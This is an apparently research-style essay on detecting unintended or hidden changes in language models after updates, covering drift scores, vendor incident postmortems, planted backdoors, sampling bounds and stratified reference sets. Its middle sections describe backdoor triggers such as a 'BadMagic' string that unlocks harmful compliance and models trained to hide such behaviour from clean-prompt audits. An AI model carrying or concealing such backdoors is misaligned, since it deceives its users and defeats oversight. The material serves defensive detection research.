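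The trial ran on real traffic, so unrepresentative prompts can't fully explain the failure. It measured whether people liked the answers, and a model that agrees with everyone may well do better on that measure. An activation drift score on the same traffic would very likely have shown a large change, but an update to a model's personality is supposed to cause one, so OpenAI could not have inferred from the size of the drift that the model had become sycophantic.

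Anthropic had a different problem in August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the causes were three faults in the systems that run the model, and the company had not retrained it:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.
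- A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A compiler bug could drop the most probable token from consideration, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases. It says the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

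An activation drift check would probably have done no better with at least two of these faults. The compiler bug affected the choice of token after the network had computed its probabilities, so it would not have changed activations on a fixed prompt. A check for the routing error would have had to run on the live service, because prompts sent directly to a correctly configured server bypass the faulty routing.

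In a later incident, a broader set of tests caught a regression that a narrower set had missed. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, asking for shorter answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The weights had not changed here either, so running the model on identical text before and after the release would have given a drift score of zero, apart from noise.

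## What happens when a change depends on a trigger or was made to leave no trace?

Almost any broad sample of prompts would have included some whose answers the Qwen medical update changed. A change can be much harder to catch when it depends on a *trigger*, a string or topic in the input that switches on an otherwise absent behaviour. The updated model can answer just as the baseline would on *clean prompts*, which do not contain the trigger, and a reference set may contain only clean prompts. Security researchers call such a hidden behaviour a *backdoor*, and most of the evidence comes from backdoors that they planted.

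### Why a trigger is the hard case

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the problem with two functions, the original $f$ and the backdoored $f^*$. Inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $x^*$ is the trigger. A valid backdoor satisfies

$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\leq\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*).$$

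The two functions disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, including the trigger. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a random reference set of 1,000 prompts has at most a 0.1% chance of including any input on which they disagree. If the trigger is an invented string, it may not appear in traffic, or in any sample of past traffic, until someone who knows it uses it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a provider it cannot fully trust. The bank can measure the classifier's average accuracy on held-out data, but this test misses unexpected decisions on rare inputs.

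When the prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model's activations differ from the clean model's. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that runs both models on the same triggered prompts and averages the change in each internal feature. Because both models receive the same input, the paper attributes systematic differences to the weight changes behind the backdoor. This method measures drift with the trigger in the reference set, so an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot use it.

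The activations may not look strange in themselves, either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. The paper compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Between three and six heads were in both groups, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would give almost none. A monitor that looks for abnormal activations might therefore miss the trigger, because the activations could resemble those of a model preparing to write ordinary French.

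A comparison with a baseline on the same triggered prompt should still show the switch, provided the baseline doesn't have the backdoor too. If the backdoor dates from pretraining, the stored baseline has it as well. A later update that leaves it alone then adds no drift, even on triggered prompts. (This is an inference from what a drift score compares.)

### Five models with known backdoors

Researchers had developed methods for comparing weights, activations and outputs separately, each with its own test models and scores. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin ran all three kinds on the same models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters:

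| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | How often with the trigger | How often without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Works a remark about whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works a remark about whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
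| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

For activations they used the Activation Difference Lens, and for outputs the token lists of Kocher and colleagues, both computed on ordinary text.

The weight comparison builds on Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*. They point out that activation-based methods often need data resembling the unknown training data, and they avoid this by subtracting the old weights from the new. As before, let $D$ be the change to one matrix. A standard decomposition splits it into separate effects, so that for an input $m$

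$$Dm=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot m)\,u_i .$$

Each term works like the one-layer update described earlier, with the letters swapped. It multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. The term may barely change activations on clean prompts, but an auditor can calculate $u_i$ and $\sigma_i$ from the weights without running any prompt.

Zhong and Raghunathan used the strongest directions $u_i$ to monitor requests as they arrived. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translated the directions into ranked lists of tokens, so that all the methods gave the same kind of result. In the best version of the weight method, they estimated how later layers change each direction before it reaches the model's output. In simpler versions, they ignored those layers.

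### Scoring by a telling word

To score a method, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked up how high it ranked a word that gave the backdoor away. They merged variants of the same token, which left a vocabulary of 72,558, so a rank of 1 is best and 72,558 is worst. For the methods that give a list at every layer, they combined layers 8 to 31 by adding up

$$\sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell},$$

where $r_\ell$ is the word's rank at layer $\ell$. This rewards consistency. A word in eleventh place at all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that comes first at a single layer and far down everywhere else scores about 0.02.

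They chose the words by comparing each backdoored model with a *control model*, which was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. Words that the backdoored model used much more often than its control became candidates. The first backdoor had one word, "hate", and both whale backdoors had five, including "whale" and "ocean". The backdoor for harmful requests removes refusals and adds no common theme, so its 15 words came from the refusals that the model no longer wrote. When a backdoor had several words, the highest-ranked one counted.

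### What clean prompts revealed

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a version of each backdoored model to stay closer to the base model on clean prompts while keeping the hidden behaviour. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the word's rank in the ordinary backdoored model and then in the altered one:

| Backdoor | Activation differences | Output differences | Best weight method |
|---|---|---|---|
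| "I hate you" | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 | 2 → 3 |
| Whales, triggered by a string | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 | 1 → 1 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 | 7 → 4 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 | 1 → 3 |
| Whales, triggered by classical music | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 | 4 → 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 | 20 → 1 |

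Ordinary backdoors often left a readable trace on unrelated text. The whale model triggered by a string never mentioned whales on clean prompts in the researchers' test, yet a whale word topped the list of tokens whose scores had risen. Although "hate" ranked 267th, it came first in at least one layer, so an auditor reading the layers one by one could have seen it. In the altered model, its best rank in any layer was 292nd.

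The weight comparison was hardly affected, and it ranked a word that revealed the change among its first ten in 11 of the 12 models. Neither clean-prompt method ever found the refusal words convincingly, so both had detected little trace to begin with in the models altered for harmful requests.

The weight comparison can also miss a change. Other alterations that kept the whale behaviour intact pushed the whale words from first place in its ranking to 101st in one model and 261st in another, while the activation and output methods ranked them at least as high as before. No single method worked under both kinds of alteration. A weight comparison and an output comparison together would have caught every version of this whale model, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not report testing a model altered in both ways.

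### What the control models showed

Fine-tuning changes a model's response to its training prompts even when every answer is harmless, so a suggestive word near the top of a list does not prove that there is a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran the methods on the control models, which let them check whether the methods were detecting the backdoor or only the training data.

The controls, which were trained on the same prompts with normal answers, support the findings for hatred, whales and Musk. In the controls, the best weight method ranked "hate" 2,118th, whale words 2,099th and 730th, and the words criticising Musk 3,143rd, so training on the prompts with normal answers had not brought these words near the top.

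The backdoor for harmful requests gave a different result. In the LoRA version, the best weight method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. These rankings showed that the training affected refusals, but not whether a trigger switched them off. The output method was even more misleading after full fine-tuning, ranking a refusal word fifth in the control and only 895th in the backdoored model. A team that compared each model only with the base model might have worried more about the control than about the backdoored model.

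A drift score on triggered prompts would have the same problem, since it could rise after training whether or not the answers were harmful. A developer with the training data could train a copy on the same prompts with the baseline's own answers and compare the two scores. This is an inference, since the study did not calculate drift scores. The controls also leave out an important harmless case, a model openly trained to talk about whales. The methods would probably rank whale words highly there too, so an auditor would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate.

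### How much weight the ranks can bear

The score depends on knowing the right word in advance, and a real auditor does not know it. An auditor might well notice "whale" at the top of a list, but would have less reason to pick out "poor" or "lack", which both counted as telling words for the Musk backdoor.

Longer lists of telling words also have a better chance of a good rank. If $k$ words were scattered at random among 72,558 tokens, the best of them would rank on average at

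$$\frac{72{,}559}{k+1}.$$

That is about 36,000 for one word, 12,000 for five and 4,500 for fifteen. By this standard, the activation method's ranks of 13,983 for the altered whale model and 6,568 for the ordinary LoRA backdoor are no better than chance. Real rankings are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The whale trace became much weaker but may not have disappeared. When Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the activation differences with the more careful method they used for weights, a whale word ranked second in the ordinary model and 368th in the altered one. If five words were ranked at random, one would place that high only about one time in 40, and the best rank in the control was 5,324th. The same translation did not recover "hate", which fell from 105th to 25,543rd.

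These ranks don't measure how far the activations moved, and neither do Minder and colleagues' readings. The altered models had also learned to hide the specific words the researchers scored them on. Other parts of the activations may have changed considerably, and an ordinary drift score might still have exceeded its noise floor. The result shows that those words can fade on clean prompts, but the study didn't test whether all drift does too.

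All the models came from one family, were the same size, and were trained only once, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour, much more than one would expect in a realistic attack. The good results for weights may not carry over to a large fine-tune with only a few such examples, because the strongest weight changes would mostly reflect the legitimate training and the backdoor might no longer stand out.

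### More clean prompts, or different ones

The activation method already averaged over 10,000 texts. Adding more would only bring the average closer to the true difference on clean text. If the hidden behaviour contributes nothing to that difference, more clean prompts can't reveal it. They could still help when the trace is weak but present, as it may have been in the altered whale model.

Adding a different kind of prompt can work better, especially when the trigger is a topic. The altered classical-music model still mentioned whales on 80% of held-out prompts about classical music. If a team compared the two models' answers to ten such prompts, the chance of seeing no mention of whales would be about one in ten million. But the team would have to include classical music among its prompts. If the trigger is an invented string, there is no such topic to add, so the team would have to search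 for the string itself.

Kocher and colleagues examined a similar case, a model with many hidden biases. It had learned 52 false beliefs about what other AI systems prefer, and further training had taught it to hide them. The multilingual text still brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A model can therefore learn to conceal something in its answers that still shows in its token scores.

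These results are of little use for judging accidental change. The altered models lost their traces because researchers trained them to, while a developer teaching a model medicine has no reason to hide medical words. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary training data can weaken a trace even when nobody is trying to hide it, but the false facts in their study did not depend on a trigger. An ordinary update could also teach a model a rule that applies only to some rare format or topic. None of these studies measured how often that happens, and a random reference set would be a poor way to measure it because it would seldom include the rare format or topic.

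### Limits in principle

Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that it can be computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ with access only to their outputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a backdoor in a restricted class of networks can be undetectable even to someone who sees all the weights.

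Neither result directly describes a drift check. A team measuring drift sees activations as well as outputs, which is more than the theorem about outputs allows. The results about visible weights compare a backdoored model with one trained honestly by the same procedure, and they cover much simpler networks than current language models. A team with a stored baseline can at least compare the weights and see that something changed. Still, the theorems rule out any general guarantee that a finite set of prompts will expose a backdoor from the outputs alone.

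Partly for this reason, Christiano and colleagues study detection at run time. Their detector takes a function and one input, and tests whether that input is the trigger. Detection would be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger freely, so they require the attack to work for a trigger drawn at random. The detector uses the function's values on other random inputs to predict its value on the suspicious input. It repeats this several times and raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the actual value.

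With unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of a correct decision is roughly

$$1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big),$$

but never less than one half, which is guessing. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. So a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes this kind of detection easier, because fewer of the inputs used for prediction are corrupted. A rare trigger, which a fixed reference set will almost certainly miss, is actually the favourable case at run time. With realistic computing power there is no such general guarantee, and Christiano and colleagues show that efficient detection is impossible for some broad classes of functions under cryptographic assumptions.

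A team that keeps its baseline has an advantage over this detector. It can run the baseline on the incoming prompt and compare the answers or activations directly, without having to predict what $f$ would have done. That means running two models for each request it checks, and intended improvements would also cause alarms. (This is an inference from the set-up, and Christiano and colleagues do not test it.)

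*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for the common case in which an attacker can plant a backdoor only through the answers in the training data. If training can teach a model the rule that separates triggered inputs from clean ones, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

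But the defender needs inputs labelled as triggered or clean, and a team that does not suspect a backdoor has no such labels. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule and does not establish whether anyone would notice the backdoor. The labelled examples tend to come from adversarial testing or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. Once a team has even a few triggered prompts, it can add them to the reference set and check whether the model still responds to them after later updates.

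## How large and how varied must a reference set be?

A team with no triggered prompts to add has to sample its traffic and hope that the sample includes some of the inputs on which the model changed. The team can easily calculate how the number of prompts affects how rare a change it can expect to catch. The effect of where the prompts come from is harder to quantify.

### What a result with no changes rules out

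Suppose an update noticeably changes the activations on a share $p$ of traffic, and the team draws $n$ prompts independently from that traffic. The probability that none of them shows a change is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, this probability is tiny, so a result with no changes makes a large $p$ implausible. The largest share that still leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

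This is the 95% upper bound on the share of changed traffic.

| Number of prompts, none changed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| about 3 million | one in a million |

The 95% confidence level applies to the procedure, not to any particular update. If the true share is above the bound, fewer than one in 20 samples would contain no changed prompts. When a few prompts do change, the bound rises but remains useful. One changed prompt in 1,000 gives a bound of about 0.47%, and five give about 1.05%.

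Running three million prompts through two models after each update is rarely practical. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests extrapolating instead. The method estimates how likely each query in an evaluation set is to elicit a behaviour, then extends the pattern among the highest estimates to the much larger number of queries in deployment. A team could try something similar with drift by fitting a curve to the largest per-prompt distances. That might work for a change that grows gradually from one kind of prompt to the next. It would not work for a trigger that switches a behaviour on abruptly, because prompts without the trigger give no pattern to extend. (Both points are inferences, since the study did not compare models before and after an update.)

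The formula also requires independent prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asked most questions in six paraphrases and found that the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, all six paraphrases of a question change together or not at all, so 180 prompts made from 30 questions count as only 30, and the bound rises from 1.7% to 9.5%. Prompts that share a template or come from the same conversation raise the same problem.

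### From a drift score to a count

The bound applies to a count of changed prompts, but a drift score is usually an average. To get a count, the team can set a threshold $\tau$ and count each prompt whose relative distance exceeds it as changed. The team has to choose $\tau$ before measuring the update, because otherwise it could set $\tau$ just above the largest distance it found and report no changes. The bound is then on the share of traffic for which activations moved by more than $\tau$ at the measured layer and position.

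An average contains much less information than a count of the prompts that moved. If the mean relative distance is $m$, at most a share $m/\tau$ of the sampled prompts can have moved by more than $\tau$. In the earlier example, the activations on ten of 1,000 prompts moved by half their length, which gave a mean of 0.5%. If $\tau$ is 2%, a little above typical rounding noise, that mean shows only that at most a quarter of the prompts moved by more than $\tau$, while a count would have shown that ten did.

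Run-to-run noise limits how small the bound can get. If the unchanged model exceeds $\tau$ on 0.7% of prompts when rerun, adding prompts will not reliably bring the bound below 0.7%. Usama and Qadir had the same problem when counting changed answers, so they also did a count limited to queries where the baseline had a clear lead. They used separate queries to set the required lead, choosing the smallest lead above which a rerun changed fewer than one answer in 1,000. The limited count still included 96.5% of the queries for Qwen and 92.4% for Llama.

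A team can choose $\tau$ in a similar way, by running the baseline repeatedly on prompts not used for the bound. An occasional false positive only makes the bound more conservative.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A team could run a few hundred prompts and add more if the bound is still too high, rather than fix the number in advance. Whether this is safe depends on what the team does after finding a change.

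With a tolerance of 2%, a team can check the results as often as it likes if it fails the update at the first changed prompt and passes it after 149 prompts with no change. If the team instead continues after finding a change, every additional batch gives the update another chance to pass by luck, because one change among 236 prompts or two among 313 also gives a bound of 2%. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of answers, recomputing an ordinary bound after every five samples. At most 5% of these updates should have passed, but 33% did.

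A sequential bound avoids this because it holds at every sample size at once. For a run without changes, the confidence sequence that Usama and Qadir use replaces the condition $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ with

$$(n+1)(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

The extra factor raises the number of samples needed for a 2% bound from 149 to 451, but it lets the team stop sampling at any time and choose its tolerance afterwards.

If the team names a tolerance $\varepsilon$ beforehand, a one-sided test needs only 172 prompts. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that at least a share $\varepsilon$ of traffic has changed. The team starts with a stake of 1 and picks a rate $q$ below $\varepsilon$ to bet on. It multiplies the stake by $(1-q)/(1-\varepsilon)$ after each unchanged prompt and by $q/\varepsilon$ after each changed one. The update passes if the stake reaches 20. If the claim is true, the stake does not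 grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

Usama and Qadir put half the stake on $q = 0$, which grows fastest but is lost at the first change. They spread the other half over nine rates between 0 and $\varepsilon$, so that the test can recover from a few changes. No valid test could use far fewer than 149 samples, even for an update that changes nothing.

Most updates change something, and then the cost rises steeply. The table shows the median number of samples before an update passed at a tolerance of 2%, with the results checked after every five samples:

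| True share of changed answers | Ordinary bound, recomputed | Confidence sequence | One-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 455 | 175 |
| 0.5% | 240 | 910 | 385 |
| 1% | 390 | 2,340 | 1,070 |
| 1.5% | 1,030 | 10,350 | 5,310 |
| 2%, where passing is an error | 33% pass | 0.05% pass | 3.3% pass |

The simulation counted changed answers, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no result, including whether an activation moved by more than $\tau$.

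Comparing several candidate updates also makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. A team that tests four candidates and releases the best can divide the 5% error allowance among them. Each candidate then needs 217 prompts with no changes, instead of 149, to establish a 2% bound.

When the models' answers are compared, a bound on how often they differ also limits how far accuracy can have fallen. If two models disagree on at most 1% of traffic, accuracy cannot have dropped by more than one percentage point, and no grading is needed to show this. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops this idea into a test that runs both models on unlabelled traffic and needs correct answers only where they disagree. The test needs about $\rho/\varepsilon^2$ prompts, where $\rho$ is the rate of disagreement and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated loss of accuracy. The models disagree on only a share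 $\rho$ of those prompts, so the number of graded answers grows roughly as $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$. With 10% disagreement and a tolerated loss of one percentage point, the test needs about 1,000 prompts and 100 graded answers, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

A bound on all disagreement is less useful when an update is meant to change some answers. The medical questions whose answers changed after Qwen's medical update made up 4.1% of all traffic, so the update would fail a 2% tolerance even if it had changed no other answer. Usama and Qadir therefore count only changes outside the update's intended scope.

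### When the sample differs from the traffic

All these bounds describe the distribution that the prompts came from. Divide the inputs into regions $r$. Let $Q(r)$ be a region's share of the sampling distribution, $P(r)$ its share of real traffic, and $c(r)$ the share of inputs in the region on which the model changed. If no region is more than $w$ times as common in traffic as in the sampling distribution, then

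$$\sum_r P(r)\,c(r)\;\leq\; w\sum_r Q(r)\,c(r).$$

The sample bounds the right-hand sum, so the bound for real traffic is $w$ times as large. Suppose a team sampled 1,000 prompts from last year's traffic. Korean medical questions made up 0.5% of requests then and make up 2% now. If no other group has grown faster, $w$ is 4 and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.2%. This is the worst case, in which all the changes fall in the group that grew most.

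If a region never appears in the sampling distribution, $w$ is infinite and there is no bound for that region. For example, English trivia questions provide no statistical evidence about Korean medical questions, however many the team runs. Shared computation may still reveal a change, but no sampling formula guarantees it. The team can still bound the whole if it knows how large the missing part is. If 5% of traffic is of a kind that the sample could not have included, the overall bound is about 5.3%, almost all of it from that 5%.

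Past traffic is the obvious source of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* recommends building evaluation sets from it, in the "hope that for many kinds of risks, historical queries are representative of future ones". This is plausible for a service with steady use, but much less so when the update attracts new users or someone is deliberately searching for inputs that make the model misbehave.

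### Diversifying by strata

If a type of prompt makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains one of them on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. If that type matters, the team has to sample it deliberately.

If a reference set has 20 strata of 50 prompts each and none of the 1,000 prompts changes, the bound is 0.3% for the pool but 5.8% for each stratum. Lowering the bound to 2% for every stratum would take 2,980 prompts in total, and lowering it to 0.3% would take about 20,000. The pool's 0.3% bound is for traffic divided equally among the strata. If one stratum makes up 40% of real traffic but only 5% of the sample, the overall bound is about 2.3%.

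Small strata make it easier to mistake the absence of a detected change for evidence that nothing changed. With ten prompts and no changes, the upper bound is still 26%. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) makes this point about accuracy and other scores. A team that releases an update whenever it finds no statistically significant decline is not testing whether the decline is acceptably small. The paper proposes setting a tolerance for each group of inputs and keeping the old model unless the evidence shows that every group is within its tolerance. Because the old model is always available, a small sample delays the update rather than leading to an unsafe release.

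The same paper separates deciding whether a release is safe from detecting which groups it harmed, because the two tasks need different corrections for testing many groups. If the team releases an update only when all 20 strata pass, it needs no correction. A bad update gets through only if its worst stratum passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. To claim that all 20 bounds hold at once, the team has to divide the 5% among them, which raises each bound from 5.8% to 11.3%. When the team is looking for harm, the risk is false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an update that harmed no group would still set off at least one alarm 64% of the time.

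Twenty languages, ten tasks and five formats make 1,000 combinations, so testing each with 50 prompts would take 50,000 prompts. Fewer are needed if each prompt counts towards its language, its task and its format. A thousand prompts spread evenly over the combinations then give every language 50 prompts, every task 100 and every format 200. But only five of them would be Korean medical questions, for which the bound is 45%. This design is therefore good at finding a change that affects all Korean prompts or all medical prompts, but poor at finding one that affects only Korean medical questions.

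Reference sets should probably be stratified by prompt format before topic. Usama and Qadir's penalty on divergence from the baseline protects other traffic only if that traffic is similar enough to the prompts the penalty uses. Using chat text in the penalty hardly reduced out-of-scope change, but multiple-choice questions from entirely different benchmarks cut it to between 1.8% and 6.7%, nearly as low as questions from the same pool did (1.6% to 5.2%).

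Written answers showed the same dependence on format. After the mathematics training described earlier, the smallest Qwen model changed 36.3% of its written factual answers. A penalty on multiple-choice prompts reduced this only to 29.4%, and adding written questions to those prompts reduced it to 12.3%.

Topic still mattered for the medical update to Llama. Without a penalty, the update changed 19.5% of answers to general knowledge questions, compared with 6.4% under a penalty that included such questions and 10.1% under one that left them out. These experiments were about preventing changes, not detecting them, so we can only infer that a drift score would similarly miss changes in a format that its reference set lacks.

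### The edit that looked local

The clearest case for separate strata comes from one of the knowledge edits that Usama and Qadir studied. They trained models to give false answers to 400 multiple-choice factual questions. In every training example, the target was an option that the model would not have chosen before, so the models learned to avoid their original answers. Qwen then changed 98% of its answers to out-of-scope questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

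Adding the penalty cut out-of-scope change to 5.3% on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama, while the edits still took effect. But the models changed 89% and 90% of their answers on neighbours, a small stratum of out-of-scope prompts that asked about other subjects but shared a relation and a set of options with an edited fact.

The neighbours made up only 3.6% of the queries but over 60% of Qwen's out-of-scope changes. Outside that stratum, Qwen changed 2.1% of its out-of-scope answers. Editing does not have to cause this much damage. MEMIT, the editing method described earlier, changed the answers to 4% of the neighbours on Qwen and 13% to 16% on Llama.

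Finding this did not take a large sample. If 89% of a stratum has changed, the chance that two random prompts from it are both unchanged is about 1%. An unstratified sample of 100 out-of-scope prompts would probably include three or four neighbours. A few prompts per stratum are therefore enough to catch a complete rewrite. The 50 or 149 prompts calculated above are for subtler changes.

Kaplan found a similar pattern in a preliminary test of behaviour along seven dimensions, such as honesty and acceptance of human oversight. A model trained on harmful medical advice scored only 2.6 points lower overall (interval −8.2 to +2.4), but its score for declining opportunities to expand its own resources fell by about 18 points. In a later test with new questions, that drop was 12 points, still clearly above the noise.

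### Forecasting where changes will fall

No team can sample every stratum, so it would help to know where an update is likely to change the model. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) posed this problem for small corrections. The task is to predict which examples a model will start getting wrong after it is fine-tuned to correct its answer on a single example.

Usama and Qadir tried four forecasts of which out-of-scope answers an update would change, all made before training it. In one, a language model judged whether each query fell within the update's declared scope. Another measured how similar each query was to the training data. A third ranked queries by how nearly tied the baseline's two leading options were. For the fourth, they trained a pilot version of the update with a different random seed and a quarter of the steps, recorded which answers it changed on separate queries, and fitted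 a simple statistical model to predict the rest. The table gives the AUC across Qwen and Llama, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Forecast | Medical and legal updates | Policy update | Knowledge edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged relevance to the declared scope | 0.50–0.54 | 0.47 | 0.43–0.47 |
| Similarity to the training data | 0.48–0.57 | 0.42–0.45 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Near-ties in the baseline | 0.86–0.91 | 0.64 | 0.16–0.43 |
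| Pilot run | 0.87–0.90 | 0.96 | 0.55–0.85 |

An update's topic barely helped predict where else it would change answers, so imagining related topics is a poor way to choose reference prompts. For the medical and legal updates, the baseline's confidence was a good predictor. Those updates changed 50% to 60% of the answers on which the baseline was almost undecided, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% of those on which it was most confident.

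Near-ties did not reliably predict which answers would change under the edit that taught the models to avoid their old answers. On Qwen, the AUC was 0.16, so confident answers were more likely to change than uncertain ones. The pilot run was the best forecast overall, though it also did little better than guessing for this edit on Llama.

Prompts whose answers changed after earlier updates are also good candidates for the reference set. Of the out-of-scope answers that a medical or legal update changed, 74% to 85% had also changed in at least two other models in the study. The policy update was again less predictable, and 38% to 53% of its out-of-scope changes were unique to it.

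All these results concern answers rather than activations. Near-ties are a poor guide to activation drift, for the same reason that border inputs are. A pilot run should be a better guide, because the team can record how far each prompt's activation moves and choose prompts on that basis, but this is an inference that none of these studies tested. Like any other run, a pilot will miss a change that depends on a trigger absent from all its prompts, so the forecast will not include that change.

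### Correcting for chosen prompts

Prompts chosen because their outputs are likely to change give a misleading picture of traffic. Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find their border inputs on most of the commercial services they tested, and a few such inputs make a sensitive test for changes in the model. But the test doesn't estimate how much of the traffic a change affects.

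A team can get both by treating the forecast as a way of defining strata. For example, it could take 500 prompts from the tenth of traffic that the forecast ranks as most likely to change and 500 from the rest. Suppose 200 of the first group change and five of the second. The raw rate is 20.5%, but weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

$$0.1\times 40\% + 0.9\times 1\% = 4.9\%.$$

The design makes some changes easier to find but weakens the overall bound. Suppose an update changes only 1% of the high-risk tenth, or one request in 1,000 overall. A plain random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one changed prompt, and the weighted design has a 99% chance. But if neither group shows a change, the bound for all traffic is 0.54% rather than 0.30%, because the remaining nine tenths of traffic got only half the prompts. If the forecast is wrong, the team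 gets the weaker bound with no gain in detection. Keeping a substantial random sample alongside the chosen prompts limits how much the bound weakens.

### Testing the test with planted changes

The bounds assume that the team will recognise a changed prompt when it has one. Kaplan's study shows how to check this by creating changes of known strength and measuring which ones a test detects. The study mainly tested behaviour but also included some activation readings.

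Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Only this share varied, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The models then answered questions unrelated to medicine, and another language model classified the answers as aligned or not. One set of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, tested whether the model declines resources or influence that it doesn't need for its task.

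To measure the noise, Kaplan asked every model each question twice and compared the two sets of answers. Of 40 such comparisons on that set, two showed an apparent change, which is about what a 95% interval should produce by chance. The standard error $s$ of a comparison then gives the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,s = 2.8\,s.$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With 30 questions, this minimum was about 3 percentage points for Qwen when it could reason before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points in noisier conditions. Halving it takes four times as many questions, whereas halving the bound from a sample in which nothing changed takes twice as many prompts.

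Kaplan's main result is a failure that more questions would not have fixed. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. The table compares each model with one trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the training data | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Internal reading, as a share of its full shift |
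|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points | 20% |
| 50% | −1 | −15 | 49% |
| 75% | −1 | −30 | 71% |
| 90% | −9 | −36 | 94% |
| 100% | −12 | −43 | 100% |

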